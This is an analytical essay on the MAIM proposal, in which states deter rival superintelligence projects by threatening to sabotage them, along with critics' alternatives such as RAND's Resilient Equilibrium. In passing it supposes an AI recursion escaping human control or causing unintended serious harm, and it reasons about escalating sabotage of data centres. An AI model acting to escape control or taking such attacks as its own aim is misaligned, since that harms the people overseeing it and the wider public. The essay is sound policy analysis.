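# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: What It Assumes About Visibility, Vulnerability, Takeoff Speed and Leads

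## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed condition among great powers in which a state that races to build superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced the idea and the name in *Superintelligence Strategy*, posted on 7 March 2025 and revised on 14 April. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. MAIM is the first part of the strategy they recommend. The other parts are keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces.

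TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece by the same authors published the week of the paper's release, works through a hypothetical case. China pulls ahead of the American laboratories and is close to building an AI that can improve itself. The United States does not know whether China will keep control of it, and has reason to be afraid either way. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state with a superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control and everybody's if it loses control. The United States therefore threatens cyberattacks on the Chinese data centers. According to the opinion piece, Xi Jinping would respond the same way to an American project, and so would Vladimir Putin, although Putin has little chance of getting the technology first.

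The term MAIM covers two claims. The first is a description: Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in", because sabotage is fairly easy and the motive for it is strong. The second is a recommendation that states turn this impulse to sabotage into a stable arrangement with known rules. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls these "descriptive" and "normative" MAIM. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) On the descriptive version, threats of sabotage will keep the United States from building superintelligence alone. On the normative version, the safest path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together with those threats still in place, and people who want a good outcome should work towards that. The two versions need different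 evidence, since proof that China would attack an American project would support the description but leave open whether anybody is safer as a result.

### The vocabulary of the race

In the paper, superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system that outdid the best weapons engineers at engineering and the best diplomats at diplomacy would be much closer to this than a program that beats every grandmaster at chess, which is only one such task.

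The route that most worries Hendrycks and colleagues is an *intelligence recursion* (recursion for short), in which a population of AIs designs the next generation of AIs fully autonomously. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, distinguishes this from research in which AI assists people. A laboratory whose engineers hand most of their coding to AI is still doing assisted research, but one that sets thousands of AIs to work on their own successor, with hardly any human involvement, has begun a recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the scale with a tenfold speedup, which would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

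*Takeoff speed* is how fast AI capability rises once AI does most AI research. A takeoff would be very fast if the step from a competent artificial researcher to superintelligence took two weeks, and slow if it took three years.

A *lead* is how far one state's AI is ahead of another's, measured in months of progress at the current pace. If the best Chinese model of October matches the best American model of the previous April, the American lead is six months. A recursion changes how much progress a month represents. Suppose a state with a six-month lead starts a recursion that runs at ten times the old pace. By the time the second state reaches the same starting point, the first has made as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace.

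Hendrycks and Khoja fear that this process would end in a *strategic monopoly*, a position so strong that no rival could resist, even one with nuclear weapons. A state whose AI engineers had built a reliable shield against ballistic missiles, for instance, could disregard most of another country's nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja name missile defense, new kinds of drones and destructive cyberweapons as possible routes to such a monopoly, but they put more weight on the general ability to invent and field new weapons faster than rivals can counter them.

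### How deterrence works

Deterring a state means keeping it from doing something by making the act look worse than holding back. The deterring state needs a *red line*, the activity or threshold that would trigger a response. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the recursion itself as a red line. They concede that a threat to attack at "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be too vague to shape a rival's expectations. The deterring state also needs a credible threat. Credibility is the other side's estimate of how likely the deterring state is to carry out the threat.

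In Schaub's (2009) account of coercion, the adversary compares the expected value of complying with that of defying, and a threat works if it makes defiance the worse option. It can do so in two ways. *Deterrence by denial* reduces the expected benefits of defiance by making the act likely to fail. *Deterrence by punishment* adds harm beyond the failure of the act itself. For example, a bank vault that nobody can open deters robbery by denial, while a long prison sentence deters it by punishment.

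A little algebra shows how the pieces fit together in the case of AI. Let *p* be the chance that a project succeeds if nobody interferes, *B* what success is worth to the state running it, and *C* what the project costs. Racing is then worth *pB − C*. Now let a rival threaten sabotage. Call the chance that the rival acts *q*, the chance that its sabotage works *s*, and any further harm it inflicts *K*. The value of racing becomes

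*p*(1 − *qs*)*B* − *C* − *qK*

Denial enters through *qs* and punishment through *qK*. In an invented example, success is worth 100, the project has a 50 percent chance of succeeding and costs 10, and the rival threatens no extra punishment. Racing is worth 40 if the rival does not interfere. If the rival is 90 percent likely to act, and 90 percent likely to disable the project when it does, the value of racing drops to just below zero. If the rival is only 50 percent likely to act, the value is 17.5. A state that values holding back at zero would therefore hold back when the likelihood of action is 90 percent and race when it is 50 percent, even though the rival's ability to do damage is the same in both cases.

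MAIM relies mainly on denial. Sabotage is meant to make the project fail, and losing the project is most of the penalty. This leaves it open to an objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organization: a state that halts its program also loses it, so the threat may give the state little reason to halt.

Every quantity in the formula is an estimate made by the state that is considering racing. Even an excellent capacity for sabotage won't deter that state if it has never heard of the capacity or doesn't believe in it.

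The sabotage could be called preventive or preemptive. A state makes a *preventive attack* to stop a rival from becoming more powerful later, while a preemptive attack, in the strict usage, strikes an enemy who is about to strike. The abstract of the original paper uses the phrase "preventive sabotage", while Hendrycks and Khoja prefer "preemption" and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear program. Preventive seems the better word, because at the time of the attack the AI project has harmed nobody, and the reason for disabling it is what its owner might do once it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that a bid for total dominance can itself count as an act of war, which narrows the difference between the two terms.

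### The nuclear precedent, and where it stops

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the Cold War standoff between the nuclear superpowers. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted about four years, and over the following decades the United States and the Soviet Union each built an arsenal large enough to destroy the other even after absorbing a surprise attack, since some of its weapons, above all those on submarines at sea, would survive. Strategists call this ability a *secure second strike*. It makes starting a nuclear war suicidal. It also makes good defenses dangerous, because a state that could shoot down whatever its victim had left to fire might be tempted to strike first. In 1972 the two superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited such defenses, leaving each country open to the other's retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues draw on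 that history, and their proposal has a counterpart to the treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI projects (burying, dispersing or otherwise protecting them against attack) in ways that a rival could take for a drastic escalation.

MAIM differs from MAD mainly in timing. Under MAD a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a rival acts against a project before it succeeds. MAIM's proponents were not always careful about this distinction. Their opinion piece in TIME said that destabilizing projects "will provoke retaliation", but by September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja were insisting that MAIM is preemption and that critics had wrongly judged it as a retaliatory scheme.

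If they are right about that, some of the requirements of nuclear deterrence no longer apply. A state doesn't need to survive a first strike to disrupt someone else's training run. Its victim doesn't need to know who was responsible either, since Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project whether or not anyone can trace the attack. (Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of the proposal, had counted unreliable attribution against it.) But prevention, unlike retaliation, has to come in time. A submarine commander can fire back a week after an attack, and the threat is no weaker for the delay. A saboteur who reaches the data center after the superintelligence is finished is too late, and may by then be facing a state with a strategic monopoly.

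MAD and MAIM also differ in what counts as success. MAD succeeds as long as nobody fires, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja expect some sabotage under MAIM and do not regard it as a breakdown. They argue that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races regardless, by slowing it down and forcing it to spend money on protection. Their horizon is also shorter, since they hope MAIM will hold off the worst outcomes for some years, until states can move to an arrangement based on verification.

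### The ladder of responses

Hendrycks and colleagues call any attack meant to disable a rival's AI project a *maiming attack*, from covert interference to a missile strike. They arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder, a device nuclear strategists used to think about how a crisis worsens step by step.

The bottom rung is espionage, which a state needs in order to know when to escalate. Next is covert sabotage, which slows a project while leaving its owner unsure whether an enemy or a technical fault is to blame. Then come overt cyberattacks on data centers or the infrastructure that supports them, followed by physical strikes on the data centers. The top rung is wider hostilities, in which the conflict spreads beyond AI. As a precaution, the Center for AI Safety mentions building data centers far from cities, so that a strike on one is less likely to draw both countries into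 a larger war.

Across the ladder's rungs, a high *q* in the formula above tends to go with a low *s*, and the reverse. A state's threat of covert interference is believable because the act takes few resources and can be denied, but the damage may be slight and soon repaired. A missile strike on another great power's territory would probably do far more harm to the project, but a sensible government would hesitate a long time before ordering it. The ladder is partly an answer to this problem. Hendrycks and Khoja see the lower rungs as a way for a state to communicate growing alarm and show that it is willing to go further. They treat an early act of sabotage as a way to tell a rival that it has crossed a line when words have failed.

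This stretches the idea of deterrence. Strategists usually distinguish between deterring a state from starting something and compelling it to stop. Interfering with a project already under way looks more like compelling, even if the larger purpose is to deter the next step.

### Four premises

Hendrycks and colleagues give no numbered list of the conditions under which their proposal would work, so the list below is reconstructed from their argument and the later exchange with critics.

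- Visibility: each state can tell what its rival's AI project is doing, and how capable the systems are, well enough to notice when it nears a red line.
- Vulnerability: each state can disable the other's project reliably, and for long enough to matter.
- Moderate takeoff speed: once a recursion begins, superintelligence is still far enough away for a rival to act.
- Small leads: the leading states are close enough in capability that neither can ignore the other.

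The first three follow from the decision to rely on prevention. To stop a project before it succeeds, a state must be able to detect it and disable it. The project must also take longer to succeed than the state's *response time*, the time the state needs to detect the danger, decide what to do and disable the project. Estimates of the time available differ. David Abecassis, another critic, suggests that a recursion might take days to weeks, and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years.

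The fourth premise, that leads are small, is less explicit in the paper, and its role is harder to pin down. Putin's inclusion in the opinion piece shows that a state can threaten sabotage without being anywhere near the front of AI development, so the threat doesn't strictly require small leads, but they make it mutual. If one country were years ahead, the country behind might have no project worth disabling, and the leader might already have AI good enough to guard its data centers. Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that the United States and China are probably only months apart, and therefore doubted that either could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja do not contest the estimate, but reply that a recursion could turn a gap of months into one that can't be closed.

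IAPS's version of the argument instead rests on claims about what governments believe and how much danger they will accept: that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, that China will therefore resort to sabotage, and that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Even if all four conditions in the list held, the scheme could still fail if China saw the danger but did nothing, or if the United States carried on despite the threat.

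## The case that mutual sabotage keeps the peace

Hendrycks and colleagues' argument has five steps. The quotations are theirs, and the brackets mark where the argument relies on each of the four premises.

1. A state on the verge of superintelligence endangers its rivals whatever happens next. If it keeps control of the system it can dominate them, and if it loses control nobody is safe. In both cases, for a rival, "survival is threatened".
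2. Rivals will therefore try to stop the project, because "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". (Small leads: a state only months behind still has a position to defend, and a project of its own that the leader could attack in turn.)
3. Rivals can find out what the project is doing. (Visibility.)
4. Rivals can disable the project before it succeeds, given the "relative ease of (cyber) espionage and sabotage". (Vulnerability, and a takeoff slow enough to leave time.)
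5. The leading state knows all this. States in its position "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion", so it holds back.

If all five steps hold, the result is a standoff in which "no power dares attempt an outright grab for strategic monopoly".

Step 1 is a dilemma that promises can't resolve. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that superintelligence would serve only peaceful ends. Even if Moscow believed the assurance, it would hold only if the Americans stayed in control. Hendrycks and colleagues think an all-out recursion would probably end in loss of control, and they fear that states afraid of losing a race would accept a double-digit percentage risk of it. They contrast this with the first atomic test, before which some Manhattan Project scientists had feared that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.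 The physicist Arthur Compton would tolerate a chance of no more than three in a million, and the test went ahead after calculations put the risk lower. The risk of a recursion is harder to check in advance, because nobody can test its later stages without risking loss of control.

Step 2, the move from danger to action, has weaker support. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two cases from the early nuclear age: Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so the cases are better evidence that frightened people consider preventive attacks than that governments order them. Hendrycks and Khoja make a more modest argument that is harder to dispute. Intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology, and military hackers prepare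 attacks on it, even when much less is at stake. But using those preparations against a nuclear power is a separate decision, and the main reason to expect it is still the size of the threat in step 1.

### How far the standoff already exists

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default. They argue that it is enough for states to "collectively recognize their strategic situation", without signing any agreement.

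One reason for their confidence is that a project has to survive every rival it alarms. Suppose each rival has a 30 percent chance of acting against a project and disabling it. The project then has a 70 percent chance of surviving one rival, but only about a 34 percent chance of surviving three that act independently. Because any one rival could disable the project, the most nervous rival sets the limit for everybody. A project that Beijing could tolerate may still alarm Moscow, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk".

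It is less clear how much of this is already true. *Superintelligence Strategy* says in its abstract that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, in its summary that states are approaching it, and in an appendix that it may soon exist. Two weeks after the paper came out, Hendrycks was more cautious still. In a podcast by Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025), *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, he said that he was describing "where the world might be at later", and that he didn't think the idea had been on China's radar.

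These statements are compatible if states have the means and motive for sabotage before governments recognize the threat. But step 5 requires the leading state to expect sabotage. States are therefore exposed to sabotage by default, but deterrence can't begin until their governments understand this. Hendrycks expects that understanding to spread as more officials join what Schmidt calls the San Francisco school, people who think that very powerful AI and mass automation could arrive this decade.

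### Keeping it stable

Hendrycks and colleagues ask states to spell out the escalation ladder, so that each government knows how far the others are prepared to go and none mistakes a cyberattack on a data center for the start of a general war. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should tie sabotage to specific national interests and keep discussing red lines as the technology changes.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose measures to limit the damage. They want states to get better at disabling AI projects by cyberattack, so that they need not resort to missiles, and suggest measuring progress by counting the critical, undisclosed software flaws that could bring down a major AI project. They also want data centers in remote places, partly because missiles might miss. Hendrycks gave another reason in the interview with Frazier and colleagues: a saboteur might attack the power supply instead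 of the data center, which would also harm the residents of a nearby city that depends on the same power plant.

The least intuitive advice is to leave AI projects exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues want formal understandings against fortified data centers, since burying one would be slow and hugely expensive, and even a rumor of the attempt could frighten a rival. They also set out three levels of computer security for AI developers. They recommend the middle level, which would keep out well-financed terrorists, rather than the highest, which would also keep out the top-priority spying programs of the most capable states. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks said that security of that kind would take many years, cause the companies to lose much of their workforce, and make the situation less stable.

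A developer who followed this advice would need defenses strong enough to stop a rich terrorist group but too weak to stop Chinese intelligence. That range is narrow, and it would shrink if AI gave rogue actors hacking abilities that only states have today, which Hendrycks and colleagues warn could happen.

Inspections are supposed to ease some of this tension. A government that can threaten sabotage can also demand to inspect the target, and the owner of a data center that only runs a chatbot has good reason to prove it. The precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let unarmed foreign aircraft fly over their territory to check for hidden missile deployments. Human inspectors might steal trade secrets, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that would examine code on site and report only whether the facility was creating destabilizing models. They admit that this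 is speculative. They also propose joint off-switches for shutting projects down, but don't say how these would work.

MAIM, like MAD, works only on governments that weigh consequences and want to survive, so Hendrycks and colleagues want chip controls to keep large stocks of advanced chips away from terrorists and small pariah states. Sellers would need a license identifying the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and officials would visit to check the chips' locations against the records. The chips could also calculate their own location from signal delays. This method is accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, but that is usually enough to identify the country. Good records would also benefit the great powers by making a big secret project harder to assemble.

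### Why not stop, or try to win?

Hendrycks and colleagues reject three other strategies. They briefly discuss a hands-off approach, which would let companies sell chips to anyone and publish their most advanced models. They give more attention to a voluntary moratorium and a state-run monopoly.

Under a moratorium, the major powers would halt AI development at once, or as soon as tests found a dangerous capability such as skilled hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want exactly those capabilities, so a test that found one would give them a reason to continue. States also couldn't be sure that the others had stopped. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," they write. Hendrycks doesn't expect companies to halt voluntarily either. He told Frazier and colleagues that he would rather see countries compete over robots, chips and drones.

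A moratorium and MAIM have much the same immediate aim of delaying superintelligence, but a voluntary moratorium begins with a promise. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals won't accept that promise until somebody can detect and stop cheating. Under MAIM, states can use sabotage to stop it. Detection is a problem for both schemes, and a state relying on MAIM has to use espionage until inspections begin.

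In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, gave the monopoly strategy official backing by suggesting a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues picture a compound in the American desert, filled with chips that the government has requisitioned and with top researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese nationals. Satellites would spot it easily, and it would be open to attack. China would face the dilemma of step 1 and would not wait for the Americans to finish. Even a failed bid could do harm. In one of their scenarios, the United States pulls ahead and keeps control of a recursion but never reaches superintelligence, and Beijing still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. Hendrycks also objected, in the interview with Frazier and colleagues, that the plan took a large American lead for granted and that the race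 had since become much closer.

In a cooperative version of the monopoly, an international consortium would lead AI development. It would resemble CERN, the European physics laboratory, or the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Hendrycks and colleagues pass over this option because policymakers have shown less interest in it. That is a fair reason to doubt its prospects in Washington, but it doesn't show that a consortium would work worse than mutual threats.

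### The answer to the critics

By September 2025 the proposal had attracted much criticism, and Hendrycks and Khoja replied that much of it applied to the race to superintelligence itself. Rehman and colleagues had warned that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early, and Jason Ross Arnold had warned that a sudden jump in capability could catch states off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but deny that MAIM creates them. They argue that states racing towards superintelligence would frighten their rivals with or without MAIM. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leading models. On this view, the conflict is coming anyway, and escalation ladders and inspections make it more orderly.

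They use the same reasoning to answer another charge from Rehman and colleagues, that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". They say the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and the threat is self-defense. They concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change, since mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

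This is a good answer to anyone who compares MAIM with a world at peace, but a weaker one to critics who worry about the effect of publicizing the idea. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the main task was "socializing it", so that officials would have a strategy at hand once AI became a pressing concern. If Chinese planners had not considered attacking data centers before March 2025, persuading them to consider it would raise or lower the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja can reply that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to the stakes as American ones, and so would have thought of such attacks on their own. But this is an assumption, and it fits poorly with Hendrycks's earlier remark about China's radar.

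Their claim that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution is also only partly true. Sabotage can ruin a training run even if the developer never learns who did it. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to serve as a warning, and for that the developer has to know who was responsible. If China sabotages a run and the developer blames faulty hardware or Russia, the developer won't learn that China is willing to act.

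Other critics say MAIM lacks red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is specific enough to be one. If a recursion produced superintelligence faster than the months or years they expect, states could set earlier red lines with a wider margin of safety and use inspections to enforce them.

Proponents of mutual sabotage also deny that deterrence requires precise lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. No one has taken down the American power grid, even though "sufficiently" has never been defined. Courts also manage with imprecise words like "reasonable", while tax law, which tries to avoid them, is notably fragile.

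The grid example is weaker evidence than it seems. When Hendrycks discussed it with Frazier and colleagues, he attributed China's restraint partly to the economic ties between the two countries, which would discourage an attack with or without a nuclear threat. A blackout is also immediately obvious, while a recursion could run for some time inside a building before any outsider was sure of it. A state can deter an act while staying vague about its response, but deterrence is much harder if the state can't tell whether the act has happened.

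Hendrycks and Khoja think that warnings would be worth giving even if a state saw the threats and raced anyway. If rivals tie the harshest threats to a recursion, the state has a reason to choose less dangerous methods of research. If it keeps fortifying its data centers and refuses to negotiate, it reveals its intentions, and other governments can more easily justify tougher action. In the earlier formula, fortification raises the project's cost *C*, and the prospect of tougher action raises the further harm *K*. Whether these outweigh the prize depends on the size of *B*, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves consider a strategic monopoly enormously valuable. They say they do not believe a state would race regardless of the consequences if it anticipated such a response. They may be right, but this is a judgment about leaders that doesn't follow from the earlier steps.

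The last part of the reply explains how the standoff ends. Governments will not quickly agree to mutual inspection without a strong reason, and Hendrycks and Khoja think the fear of sabotage would give them one. Rivals that can see and stop each other's projects already have much of what an enforceable treaty needs, so the threats only have to work for "some years". Hendrycks and colleagues do want superintelligence eventually. Once ordinary AI has made countries richer and relations between them have eased, they think states could begin a "slow, multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion", with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits.

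### Prediction and advice

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether the paper was predicting MAIM or recommending it. In a later review, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, speaking only for himself, concludes that it did both. Two comments below the first essay defend the paper. In the shorter one, someone writing as one of the paper's authors ("we discuss") expects states to refine red lines through official and unofficial talks. In the longer one, the commenter responds to the confusion over prediction and recommendation, and admits that the paper could have been clearer.

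The descriptive claim in the longer comment is that states can watch and cripple AI projects that depend on vast, centralized computing power, and that they have a motive to do so when they fear either a loss of control or a large gap in capability. The gap matters more than the absolute level of capability. If both sides were confident that the gap would stay small throughout, neither would have much reason to attack. The commenter counts stealing a rival's model as a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap.

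The normative claim is that states should preserve this vulnerability as the technology changes. If future systems need fewer chips, or developers spread training over many sites and tighten their security, the commenter suggests that states could agree to keep their computing power centralized, disclose how much they have and where it is, and not harden it against attack. A state could impose some of these terms alone, for example by threatening to attack any large underground data center, but others would need the consent of other states.

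The less certain it is that AI projects will remain easy to sabotage, the more the advice to keep them that way matters. The commenter concedes that a state could escape the arrangement by dispersing its chips, concealing its progress or threatening all-out retaliation, and that poor visibility and unreliable sabotage make MAIM less stable than MAD. Neither problem seemed urgent to the commenter while security was terrible and there were few leading data centers.

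Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities, and compare their work to Cold War analysis of MAD, which was not a call for nuclear war. The comparison is partly fair, but they also advise states to prepare such attacks and to remain vulnerable to them, and that advice needs its own defense.

Delaney assesses the two claims separately. For the prediction, he gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to be disempowered, a 60 percent chance that it would then resort to effective sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these personal estimates gives about a 25 percent chance of a slowdown of at least six months.

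To judge the advice, Delaney compares a successful standoff with an unopposed American race. He multiplies the chance of making superintelligence safe in each case by the value of the future that follows, which the United States and China share after a standoff and the United States dominates after a race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of safety is 80 percent with the extra time a standoff provides and 50 percent in a hurry, and that the shared future is worth 80 and the American-dominated one 100. The standoff then scores 64 and the race 50. But the standoff might also end in nuclear war. If war counts as zero, the standoff is the better choice as long as the risk of war is below about 22 percent. If war counts as −100, the limit falls to about 8.5 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja would object that racing also risks war, and if that risk were as high as the standoff's, the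 standoff would always score higher on these figures.

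## The case against relying on sabotage threats, and what critics would do instead

Delaney compared two courses for the United States, a standoff and an unopposed race, but critics of MAIM have proposed others. Analysts at RAND propose that the great powers protect their own AI projects and promise not to attack anyone else's. David Abecassis would keep the threat of sabotage but make it much earlier, over chips and data centers. Wildeford and Delaney describe a course in which the United States continues developing AI and dares its rivals to interfere, but they call it risky and don't recommend it.

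### Resilience instead of threats

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr replied to the proposal in a RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (13 March 2025), arguing that the threat is not credible. Mazarr later argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither side could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Jason Ross Arnold examines this problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In their opinion piece for TIME, the proponents recommend stating the threat openly and expanding both surveillance and cyberattack capabilities. Those steps would make the United States better able to carry out the threat, but a rival could still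 doubt its willingness to do so.

Another RAND objection holds even if sabotage works. A state that gives up its project ends up about as badly off as if a rival had sabotaged it, so it might as well continue and hope the project survives.

In the earlier example, the state had spent nothing yet. The likelihood of sabotage cut its expected gain from racing to 9.5, just below the project's cost of 10, so it held back. Suppose instead that it has already spent 8 of the 10 when the threat arrives. Stopping would not recover that money, so only the remaining 2 counts. Continuing is now worth 7.5 and stopping is worth nothing, so the state continues, even though it expects its rival to disable the project four times out of five. A recursion, the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, would come late in a project, when most of the money has been spent.

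A partial answer to the RAND objection is that a state that avoids a recursion can still do less dangerous research. Suppose its chips would earn 10 in ordinary use, and successful sabotage would destroy them. Continuing is then worth 9.4 and stopping is worth 10, so the state stops. But this works only if the sabotage destroys something the state would otherwise keep. An attack that only spoils a training run leaves the chips intact, so the state loses little by trying. The RAND objection is thus strongest against covert interference, which is also the kind of sabotage a government could most easily bring itself to order.

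Mazarr worries most that the standoff would be unstable. Nobody can say exactly when a rival's AI becomes dangerous, so each side would watch the other obsessively and might attack after misreading what it saw. He and his colleagues called this "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The threat could also speed up the race it is meant to slow. A state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes may be able to block the strike, which gives a leading state that is already close a reason to move faster.

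One of the group's arguments helps the proponents. In his chapter of a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Karl Mueller writes that a state losing the race might gladly trade its rook for its opponent's queen. The laggard's AI project is worth less than the leader's, so the leader can't prevent sabotage just by threatening to sabotage the laggard's in return. This makes the laggard's threat more credible, as the argument by Hendrycks and colleagues requires, but it doesn't show that the leader would stop racing to avoid an attack.

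Mazarr's alternative assumes that superintelligence would arrive in many small, uneven steps. Biology and strategic decision-making involve so many interacting causes that a much more intelligent AI might not be much better at them. Even when AI makes a brilliant discovery, somebody still has to validate it and manufacture the product. On this view, no single moment gives one country power over all the others, so governments should expect a series of separate emergencies. A terrorist group might design a pathogen, hackers might use AI to attack critical infrastructure, or a model might cause serious harm that nobody intended, and bombing a Chinese data center would do little about most of these.

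He calls his strategy Resilient Equilibrium, and it has four elements:

- Restraint and reassurance. The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington makes this official doctrine, is open about its posture, works with Beijing on shared fears such as AI-designed biological weapons, and avoids using new AI capabilities in ways that look like a bid to subjugate others.
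- Intelligence. The United States learns as much as it can about AI programs in China and elsewhere, so that it knows which capabilities are moving fastest, can trace attacks, and gets early warning of misuse or loss of control.
- Investment. It keeps up in AI, and in the wider social conditions for using it well, so that it never falls far enough behind to consider something desperate.
- Resilience. It disperses, conceals, hardens, duplicates and actively defends its AI facilities. It also strengthens computer security, critical infrastructure, disaster recovery and public training across the whole society.

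Mazarr's main alternative is resilience. He wants to preserve the ability to retaliate in many ways, so that nobody could expect to get away with an attack spurred by superintelligence. He thinks this is closer than MAIM to what kept the nuclear peace, which was each side's secure second strike, because MAIM makes striking first the policy.

The promises are the weakest element, and Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* illustrates the difficulty with a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. In this model the American and Chinese economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but in a single round both choose sabotage. That supports the prediction that rivals will sabotage each other,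 but it gives less support to the hope that the prospect of sabotage will restrain them, because in the model both sides expect it and neither holds back.

Repetition can make such a promise worth keeping. In an invented example, each round is worth 3 to each side if both keep their word and 1 if both commit sabotage. A side that betrays a trusting partner gets 4, and the partner gets nothing. If one betrayal ends all cooperation, keeping the promise is the better choice as long as each side expects at least a one-in-three chance of another round. A gradual race has many rounds, but a recursion that ended in a strategic monopoly could be the last one, and a promise would be worth very little just before it. Resilient Equilibrium therefore depends on Mazarr being right about gradual progress, or at least on both governments thinking he is.

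Mazarr writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts, according to most reports, see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mueller suggests that Beijing might even be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, learn what it could through espionage, and then put the technology to better use. Sabotaging the American projects would defeat that plan.

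Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be able to come through the transition to AGI in the same way, whatever course it takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. They would make the American AI industry harder to cripple and develop countermeasures as rivals' AI-enabled forces change. According to an anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), they would also create a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, and they call the strategy relatively low-cost.

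The reviewer doubts that the cost would be low. The reviewer also thinks Frelinger and Mueller contradict themselves, because they deny that a state could reliably tell when a rival is approaching AGI but expect the new intelligence center to notice dangerous military uses of AI in time.

That charge is weak because the two tasks tolerate different amounts of error. A government that responds to a false alarm by developing a countermeasure it didn't need has wasted money, but one that responds by bombing a data center may have started a war.

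In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller is more open about the drawbacks of protection. A government pays for most defenses in advance, and some slow down the research they protect. Partial protection may achieve little, since an attacker can target whatever remains exposed. Private companies own most of the American AI industry and may resist expensive precautions. Protection also may not deter attacks. Invasions are expensive, so a general hesitates to launch one that will probably fail, but a cyberattack can be so cheap that a slim chance of success is enough to justify it.

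RAND's analysts and the proponents disagree most about how hardening looks from abroad. Mueller admits that a country can't both protect its AI as fully as possible and leave it exposed to reassure its rivals. But he points out that most protective measures add little offensive power, so a rival has less reason to fear them than a new missile force. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that rivals fear the project being protected. If Beijing believes that an American data center is about to produce superintelligence, burying the data center takes away its last chance to intervene. If it expects only somewhat better software, it has little reason to care. The disagreement about hardening is therefore largely about whether a strategic monopoly is possible.

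James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote another chapter of the collection, argues that even AGI could not give an attacker high confidence of destroying a well-prepared nuclear arsenal in one blow. The defender could use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably and disconnect its control systems from outside networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. Even with a perfect missile shield, a country would have to worry about smuggled bombs and undersea drones. If Fearon is right, a nuclear state can survive coming second in the race to AGI. Hendrycks and Khoja are less confident, because they expect the winner to field new weapons faster than anybody could counter them.

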